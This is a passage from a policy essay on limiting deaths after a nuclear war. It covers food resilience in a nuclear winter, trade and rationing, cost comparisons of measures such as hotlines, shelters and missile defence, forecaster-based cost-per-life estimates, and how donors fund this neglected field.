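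*Stocks* are available immediately. Rivers and colleagues estimate that the food stored worldwide in May could feed everyone for 12 months, before subtracting waste. ALLFED's own review, *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025), gives a figure of about six months. The higher figure includes reserves that countries normally never use, which may explain part of the gap. Some countries have far more than the average. In *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, Richards (2025) calculates that with careful rationing, American stocks could last 21 to 22 months from September, just before the main harvest, and almost 70 months from December.

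*Animal feed and biofuels* now use about 2,800 calories of crops per person per day, more than a person needs to eat. Rivers and colleagues assume that high prices would end biofuel production after six months and the use of edible crops as feed after twelve, and that governments could speed this up. Slaughterhouses can't work much faster than they do now, so the quickest way to cut feed use is to stop breeding animals. The main cost is lost income for farmers and fuel producers. According to García Martínez and colleagues, Argentina couldn't feed its own people in the worst winter without diverting these crops to people, but could feed almost four times its population if it did.

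*Cold-tolerant crops* would begin to help after about ten months. In the ALLFED plan, farmers in the tropics switch to potatoes, wheat, rapeseed and sugar beet, and potatoes' share of the world's food cropland rises from under 2% to 14%. Blouin and colleagues find that moving crops could roughly double production in the worst winter but could not prevent widespread famine. The farming costs little extra, but the seed may not exist. Shi and colleagues propose preparing kits of seed and instructions for each region in advance.

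*Seaweed* grows in cold water and weak light, and farm building could begin within a month. Iodine and digestion limit it to about 10% of the diet. It should be cheap to grow, but the plan by Rivers and colleagues requires 2,100 square kilometres of new farms a day and about 300 times today's production of synthetic rope. They cite the expansion of seaweed farming in the South China Sea as encouraging, but it grew to only 15 square kilometres in the eleven years to 2011, 1/140 of the area their plan would add each day.

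*Greenhouses* made of plastic sheeting could raise yields by about 44%. Construction would start after two months, and the greenhouses would eventually cover 190 million hectares, or 13% of the world's cropland. They are expensive for the amount of food they produce, so poor countries might build few of them.

*Sugar from wood* is made by breaking down cellulose in converted paper mills. Work on the mills could start after two months. Richards estimates that converted American mills, breweries and ethanol plants could in theory supply half the country's calories for a year, but more realistically about three months' worth of food.

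*Protein from natural gas* comes from bacteria that feed on methane in large tanks. Companies already sell it as animal feed. Construction could also start after two months, but the factories would take longer to produce much food. Feeding all Americans this way would take 16% of the country's yearly gas production and $530 billion of new factories, about $1,600 per person. People would also need other foods or supplements for a complete diet.

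### A day's food in the worst years

The table below shows the food an average person would get per day during the first four and a half years of the 150-million-tonne winter, if trade continues. The totals of 1,450 and 2,290 and the amounts for relocated crops and seaweed come from Rivers and colleagues. The first three rows and the greenhouse row are calculated from their data. The rows for animal products and factory foods are what is left over, so they are rough.

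| Source of food | Calories added | Total | Still short of 2,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving harvest, if feed and biofuels keep their usual share | 260 | 260 | 1,840 |
| Feed and biofuel crops diverted to people | 300 | 560 | 1,540 |
| Stocks, spread over 53 months | 440 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Meat, milk, fish and food saved from better harvests | 450 | 1,450 | 650 |
| Cold-tolerant crops | 350 | 1,800 | 300 |
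| Seaweed | 210 | 2,010 | 90 |
| Greenhouses | 50 | 2,060 | 40 |
| Sugar and protein from factories | 230 | 2,290 | None |

Feed and biofuels use 2,800 calories of crops today, but diverting those crops to people adds only 300 calories in the worst year because the cold destroys most of them too. Diversion therefore helps most early on, when it saves grain for later.

The final surplus is only 190 calories, so the average person would get slightly less food than they need if seaweed failed completely or if stocks were six months' worth instead of twelve. If both happened, people would lack about 11% of the food they need.

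### Trade, industry and public order

According to Rivers and colleagues, if food trade stopped, the same responses would feed only 68% of the world's people, leaving about 2.5 billion without food. With neither trade nor any response, only 15% would have food. Governments have banned food exports in much milder crises, including the rice shortage of 2007–2008, the start of the Covid pandemic and the months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Bans by a few large exporters could lead most other countries to impose their own.

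Trade would shrink even without bans. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, modelled trade in the four main crops after a war that produces 37 million tonnes of soot. They assumed that each country's exports would fall by the same percentage as its harvest, and found that most countries would lose 50% to 100% of their imports. The losses could be larger, because governments would probably feed their own people first and cut exports by more than the fall in the harvest. They could also be smaller, because the model doesn't let importers find new suppliers. ALLFED's figure of 109% of needs assumes that trade works far better than this.

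People also have to be able to afford the food. *Calculating equilibrium cereal prices during a multi-year productivity shock* (Hinge, Gajewski and colleagues, 2026) estimates that cereal prices could rise more than tenfold. Wrong forecasts would increase the harm. Optimistic ones would increase it most, probably because people would eat too much of the stored grain in the first year. Measuring the soot quickly after a war and publishing the result would therefore be a cheap way to save lives.

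Most of these plans also assume undamaged industry. García Martínez and colleagues cite estimates that yields of the main grains and soybeans would fall by 35% to 48% without fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machines. If a war cut the crops in the budget by 40% and also stopped production of factory foods and rope, the total would drop from 2,290 calories to about 1,490, close to the total without any of the new foods. Richards also assumes that America's infrastructure and population are unharmed, which fits a volcanic eruption much better than a war in which the United States is a target. The factories would be more likely to survive in countries outside the war, such as Brazil.

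None of these models includes public order. Rationing would have to hold for more than four years, and hungry people would have to leave grain in storage for later winters. Britain's rationing in the Second World War is encouraging, because the poorest people ate better than before. But Britain had a working government and imported food throughout. Riots, hoarding, mass migration or continued fighting could prevent fair distribution even where there was enough food.

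### Storing food or preparing to make it

Storing food is the simplest answer to these weaknesses, but it's expensive. A person needs roughly 220 kilograms of grain a year. If grain costs $250 a tonne, an extra year's supply would cost about $55 per person, or $440 billion for 8 billion people, not including the cost of silos and replacing old grain. Buying that much quickly would also raise food prices for poor people today.

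Research, plans and pilot plants for the new foods would cost $30 million to $300 million, according to an estimate that Rivers and colleagues take from earlier work by ALLFED's David Denkenberger and others. The grain would cost at least 1,400 times as much, but it would already exist when war came, while the plans would still require enormous spending afterwards, when governments might be unable to pay or build. For the United States alone, a year's grain would cost about $19 billion at the same price, compared with $530 billion for the methane plants, though the plants would have to be built only if the disaster happened.

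Stocks are also the only measure here that helps in the first months. If trade stopped, many people in Nigeria, which has small reserves and a late harvest, could starve before the new foods arrived. A sensible programme would pay for the plans and pilots first, because they are cheap, and then add reserves in countries like Nigeria. Laws that suspend biofuel quotas in an emergency would cost even less and could free grain for food. American ethanol plants used enough maize in 2022 to meet the calorie needs of 600 million people.

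### Whether food plans could encourage war

Food plans seem less likely to encourage war than the other measures that protect people, because they do nothing to stop warheads. Even with a perfect food plan, the explosions in the largest war in Xia and colleagues' table would kill 360 million people, many of them in the country that started it. Most of the people the plan saved would live in countries that had no part in the decision to go to war. The preparations would also help after a volcanic eruption or a crop disease, so a rival has little reason to see them as preparation for war.

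The best argument against storing food is that an attacker with several years' supply would have less to fear from "self-assured destruction", the ruin of its own harvests. But this matters only if leaders take nuclear winter seriously and expect almost no retaliation. The Pentagon leaves nuclear winter out of its planning, and an attacker is unlikely to expect so little retaliation while its enemy has submarines at sea.

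A more realistic worry is that a nuclear power with large national grain reserves could hold out longer against a blockade, which might make it more willing to start a conventional war that then turned nuclear. Reserves in poor importing countries, shared seed kits and published factory designs don't have this problem.

The benefit is also large enough to outweigh some increase in the risk of war. If a food plan saved half the people at risk of starving in the 150-million-tonne case, it would cut total deaths by 47%. By the break-even rule, that kind of war would have to become 88% more likely to cancel the gain. If the Los Alamos scientists are right that there would be little soot, the plan would save far fewer people, and a much smaller rise in risk would cancel its benefit. But leaders who expected little soot would not fear famine, so the plan could not make them more willing to go to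 war by removing that fear.

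## What the measures cost and how much risk they might remove

The table below shows that the seven measures differ enormously in price. Most of the dollar figures come from published budgets and estimates, or from simple sums based on them: the Pentagon's and CBO's for missile defence, the CATALINK planners' for a hotline, ALLFED's for food plans, and Swiss prices for shelters. The figure for limits on fighting is Founders Pledge's estimate of what research would cost, from $250,000 a year at one institution to $10 million a year across several. The other entries are judgements.

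| Measure | Order of cost | Who must act | Must an adversary cooperate? | Effect on severity | Effect on the chance of war | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on fighting | Up to $10 million a year for research, far more if they need new weapons | Leaders and war planners | Yes, during the war | Very large if they work | Could rise if small strikes look usable | Weak: war games and forecasts |
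| Hotlines | About $30 million for a first version | Governments on both sides | Yes | Large after an accident, unknown in a big war | Probably slightly lower | Weak: past crises and expert opinion |
| Alert levels | Very low for new plans, high for central warhead storage | Nuclear-armed governments | Not for new plans, yes for central storage | Moderate | Probably lower | Good on timing, weak on leaders |
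| Counterforce and missile defence | $185 billion to $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome alone | One government | No | Small against Russia, larger against North Korea | Could rise | Good on physics, weak on real attacks |
| Targets and arsenals | Low, perhaps a saving | War planners, and negotiators for caps | Not for targets, yes for verified caps | Very large | Unclear | Good on direct deaths, disputed on soot |
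| Shelters | $130 per resident to renovate the Swiss network, $600 billion for new places for all Americans | Governments, builders and households | No | Large against fallout, small near targets | Could rise slightly | Good on radiation, weak on large wars |
| Food | $30–300 million for plans, $440 billion for a year's grain for everyone | Governments, farmers and factories in many countries | No, but trading partners must | Very large in a severe winter | Hardly any | Moderate: models and a few experiments |

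A measure's price is a poor guide to its likely effect. Based on CBO's estimate, Golden Dome would cost at least 4,000 times as much as the food plans, and Russia could still overwhelm it. But that estimate covers a finished system, whereas a food plan is only preparation. Some cheap measures are hard to get adopted. For example, changing a target list costs almost nothing, but a president who wanted to do it might have to overrule the military.

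### What forecasters expect from six policies

The largest attempt to put numbers on such measures is a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. A sample of the American public said 10%.

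A month later most of the same people judged six policies. They estimated how much each would cut the risk, how likely governments were to adopt it, and how likely adoption would be if a non-profit had $500 million to spend on bringing it about. The table shows the median answers.

| Policy | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Adoption without and with the money: experts | Adoption without and with the money: superforecasters |
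|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15%, 25% | 10%, 18% |
| Fail-safe reviews | 20% | 10% | 15%, 30% | 7%, 10% |
| AI risk assessments | 20% | 7% | 20%, 30% | 9%, 12% |
| Ratifying the ban on nuclear tests | 10% | 5% | 6.5%, 10% | 5%, 7% |
| Ending the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10%, 20% | 4%, 5% |
| Signing a treaty against making more nuclear explosive material | 9% | 3% | 5%, 6.5% | 5%, 9% |
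| All six together | 50% | 42% | Not given | Not given |

The crisis network would be much like CATALINK and would include every nuclear-armed state. Participants who expected a lot from it often mentioned the Cuban missile crisis and the danger of misunderstandings. Doubters said some governments might not answer, or might use it to mislead.

None of the 96 experts and 37 superforecasters whose answers Williams and colleagues counted thought the network would raise the risk, which is some evidence against the worry that hotlines encourage brinkmanship. Participants were willing to call other policies dangerous. For example, 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters said that ending the president's sole authority would make a catastrophe more likely, mainly because it could slow the American response and weaken deterrence.

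Managing the Atom Project's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), a Harvard seminar announcement, summarises a later version of the study. That version has the same 5% and 1% figures and again finds the crisis network most promising.

Very few of the survey's experts came from East Asia or Eastern Europe, which is a serious gap when judging a network that China and Russia would have to join. The survey also doesn't separate the two ways a network could lower the forecast: preventing the first explosion, or stopping a war before 10 million people had died. The reasons participants gave are mostly about prevention.

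### From the survey to a cost per life

By the experts' medians, $500 million would raise the crisis network's chance of adoption by 10 percentage points. The network would then remove a quarter of a 5% risk:

10% × 25% × 5% = 0.125%

The money would therefore reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 0.125 percentage points. If the catastrophe killed 10 million people, that would avert 12,500 expected deaths, at $40,000 each. With the superforecasters' medians, the reduction is 8% × 15% × 1%, or 0.012 percentage points, which would avert 1,200 expected deaths, at about $417,000 each.

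Multiplying medians gives only a rough estimate, because the median answer to each question may come from a different person. Williams and colleagues also report how many percentage points each person's own forecast fell. The median fall was 0.85 points among experts and 0.1 among superforecasters, whereas multiplying the medians gives 1.25 (25% of 5%) and 0.15. The same problem affects adoption. The median forecasts rose from 15% to 25% among experts and from 10% to 18% among superforecasters. But the median expert thought the money would make adoption 1.4 times as likely, which would raise 15% to only 21%, and the median superforecaster's multiplier of 1.3 would raise 10% to only 13%.

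| How the sum uses the answers | Cost per death averted: experts | Cost per death averted: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the medians | $40,000 | $417,000 |
| Use the median fall in percentage points | $59,000 | $625,000 |
| Use the median adoption multiplier as well | $98,000 | $1.7 million |

Even the last row isn't a proper estimate, because expected deaths depend on the average forecast, and a few very worried experts can pull the average far above the median. A quarter of the experts thought the network would cut the risk by 4.4 points or more, and another quarter thought 0.02 or less. If three experts answered 0.02, 0.85 and 4.4, their average would be about 1.8, about twice the median. Using the average makes sense only if the most worried expert's forecast deserves as much weight as the others.

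The ranking of policies changes just as easily. For fail-safe reviews, multiplying the medians of the experts' figures gives a cost of $33,000 per death averted, slightly less than the network's. The same calculation with the superforecasters' figures gives $1.7 million, about four times the network's cost.

The size of the war matters even more. The survey defines a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths. If the average catastrophe killed 1 billion people, every cost above would fall to a hundredth, and the figures in the first row would be $400 and $4,170. The survey provides little information about how likely such a war is. Its main question also can't capture the benefit of measures that save lives in a very large war. A food plan that cut deaths from 5 billion to 2.5 billion would leave the forecast unchanged, because more than 10 million people would still die.

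An earlier tournament, in 2022, did ask about larger wars. Its superforecasters put the chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the world's population by at least 10% by 2050 at 1.8%, and its experts put it at 3.4%. The 2022 superforecasters thus gave a higher chance to a disaster with some 800 million deaths than the 2024 superforecasters gave to one with 10 million. The groups, dates and deadlines differ, but any disaster that kills 800 million people also passes the 10 million mark, so passing the lower mark ought to be a good deal more likely. Forecasts this small could easily be several times too high or too low.

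Whether $40,000 or $417,000 per death prevented is a good price depends on who is paying. Founders Pledge uses $3,845 as the cost of saving a life with mosquito nets. For a donor with that alternative, the network would be worth funding only if the average catastrophe killed at least about 100 million people, using the experts' median estimates, or 1.1 billion, using the superforecasters'. Governments accept much higher costs. American regulators commonly accept more than $10 million per life saved, well above every figure in the table. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending against catastrophes, without giving special weight to future generations.

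By the same arithmetic, missile defence looks like poor value. Suppose CBO's $1.2 trillion system removed the entire 5% risk estimated by the experts, including the risk of a war between India and Pakistan. If a war would kill 10 million people, the system would avert 500,000 expected deaths at $2.4 million each. With the superforecasters' estimate of 1%, the cost would be $12 million each. A real system would remove only a small part of the risk, so each death averted would cost much more.

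### What doubling donors' spending might achieve

Founders Pledge began its calculation with the $32.1 million that donors gave for nuclear security in 2021 and assumed that doubling this would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 1%. It calls the 1% figure "highly subjective", says that the whole calculation depends on it, and warns readers not to take the result literally.

The calculation multiplies the yearly chance of a very large nuclear war by the deaths it would cause, and takes 1% of the result. For most such wars, it assumes that 10% of a future population of 9 billion people would die. A separate part covers near-extinction. Founders Pledge took the chances from Metaculus, a forecasting website. With the 2022 tournament's experts instead, who implied about 0.12% a year, and leaving out near-extinction, the sum is

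0.12% × 900 million × 1% = 10,800 deaths averted

at about $3,000 each. The tournament's superforecasters implied about 0.063% a year, which gives $5,700. These are close to the price of saving a life with mosquito nets. If the extra money cut the risk by only 0.1%, both would be ten times higher. And if it raised the risk by 1%, it would cost as many lives as this sum saves, which matters because, as Scouras warns, even the direction of a measure's effect is often unknown.

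Founders Pledge also worked backwards to calculate how large a cut in risk would make the spending as good as giving cash to the world's poorest people. The same can be done with mosquito nets. At $3,845 a life, $32.1 million spent on nets would save about 8,300 people. To match that, the same money would have to cut the risk of a very large war by 0.8%, based on the forecasts of the tournament's experts, or 1.5%, based on those of its superforecasters. Working backwards is more useful because it lets readers judge whether $32 million could achieve that much.

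Food plans do fairly well by this method. If plans costing $300 million stayed useful for 20 years and could save 1% of the 800 million people a war would otherwise kill, they would cost roughly $1,600 to $3,000 per death averted, given the tournament's forecasts. That excludes what governments would have to spend after the war. The 1% is another guess. It is far below what ALLFED's models suggest, but would still be too high if burning cities produced little soot.

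The *Shallow report on nuclear war arsenal limitation* gives an estimate that is even harder to believe. It claims that lobbying for smaller arsenals is about 5,000 times as cost-effective as one of the best global health charities, gaining about 3.3 million years of healthy life for every $100,000. The report counts a death averted as 29.3 such years, so saving a life would cost less than a dollar. This result depends heavily on how likely one thinks the lobbying is to succeed.

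Lobbying and research sometimes have very large effects. In the early 1990s two American foundations, the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the MacArthur Foundation, supported work on the danger that Soviet weapons would go missing as the country broke up. Founders Pledge estimates that they spent $5–10 million. The US government then spent more than $5 billion on securing and dismantling weapons, and more than 7,500 warheads were eliminated. If the foundations deserve a tenth of the credit, and spent $10 million, each million dollars they gave removed about 75 warheads. But the two senators behind the law that funded this work were already considering it, and we can't infer much about the average grant from a famous success.

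### Where donors' money goes

Donations for nuclear security fell to about $30 million a year when the MacArthur Foundation left the field, according to Founders Pledge. Ruhl told 80,000 Hours that the film *Oppenheimer* had a budget three times as large. The $500 million in the survey equals about 16 years of donations at the current rate.

Founders Pledge estimated the share of nuclear grants that goes to right-of-boom work by reviewing those in the Peace and Security Funding Index, a database of donations, and adding others it knew of. It counted doubtful cases as right of boom and still found that the share was at most one-thirtieth. James Acton said he would be surprised if it were that high. At today's level of giving, one-thirtieth would be about $1 million a year.

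Some right-of-boom work is much more neglected than the rest. The grants from 2017 to 2022 that Founders Pledge marked as clearly right of boom add up to about $13 million. Nearly $8 million of that went to Rutgers University for research on the effects of nuclear war, and about $4.5 million went to Penn State University and ALLFED for work on emergency food. Only one grant, of $400,000, was for research on controlling escalation. The database may list some grants twice, but that wouldn't change the pattern. Founders Pledge later gave the Carnegie Endowment $2.4 million for work on controlling escalation.

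In April 2025 a group of donors that includes Founders Pledge promised another $10 million or so for nuclear research and training, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). Carnegie's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists the group's first 12 grants, worth $5.44 million. Judging by their titles, two are clearly right of boom: $650,000 to study whether deterrence can be restored after it fails, and $491,000 to model the effects of nuclear war. These two make up 21% of the money, or 47% if three projects on escalation and crisis channels are included.

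The old figure of one-thirtieth may therefore be out of date, although one round of grants is a small sample. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) announced 20 grants on the same day, including simulations for testing ways to de-escalate. Some of that money may overlap with the group's.

According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the group received nearly 500 applications and found more than $68 million worth of them promising, but could pay for only about 8%. Longview still lists controlling escalation, ending a war and helping civilisation recover under "other areas we consider" rather than among its main priorities.

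### Whether the neglect is a mistake

Founders Pledge offers eight possible explanations for the neglect. Two are the moral and political objections to planning for a nuclear war at all. Donors may also find the subject too technical, follow the government's priorities, or expect their boards to find it embarrassing. Researchers may avoid applying because they assume nobody will pay, which leaves donors with few projects to choose from. These explanations do not show that the work would fail.

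The other two explanations, that nothing can limit a nuclear war and that trying to limit one makes it more likely, would be good reasons if they were true. Both apply to some measures more than others. If every nuclear war became all-out, for example, food plans would be more valuable. Founders Pledge recommends spreading money across measures that are unlikely to all fail for the same reason. The list of grants suggests that donors have partly done this already, by funding climate and food research whose value doesn't depend on leaders' restraint.

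Governments already spend a great deal on measures to limit the damage once a nuclear war has begun. Congress gave the Golden Dome missile defence programme $24 billion in 2025, about 750 times what donors give to the whole nuclear field in a year, so missile defence is not neglected. Spending on other measures is harder to estimate because much of the planning at Strategic Command is secret, and Founders Pledge could not put a figure on that spending.

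Governments may not have covered the rest. In a story retold by Founders Pledge, Herman Kahn told a Pentagon audience in the 1970s that his institute had the world's leading experts on ending a nuclear war. When an official challenged this, Kahn replied that two junior colleagues had spent a couple of days on the subject, which was more than the whole department had done. Acton adds that Strategic Command mostly thinks about how to win, and has less training in how an enemy will interpret its moves. But he sees its interest in the subject as a reason for outsiders to work on it, because officials are easier to influence on a problem they already care about.

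Perhaps the strongest case for waiting is that governments would spend heavily once a war began, or even during the crisis before it, including on food research they had ignored for decades. A donation today therefore adds only what that later money couldn't buy. That may be very little for ration cards or a ban on biofuels, but it is nearly everything for a hotline, because two governments would have to exchange keys and agree on messages before the first explosion. New food sources fall in between. Once a war had started, money could build seaweed farms and factories within months, but it couldn't quickly replace years of crop trials or supply seed that nobody had grown.
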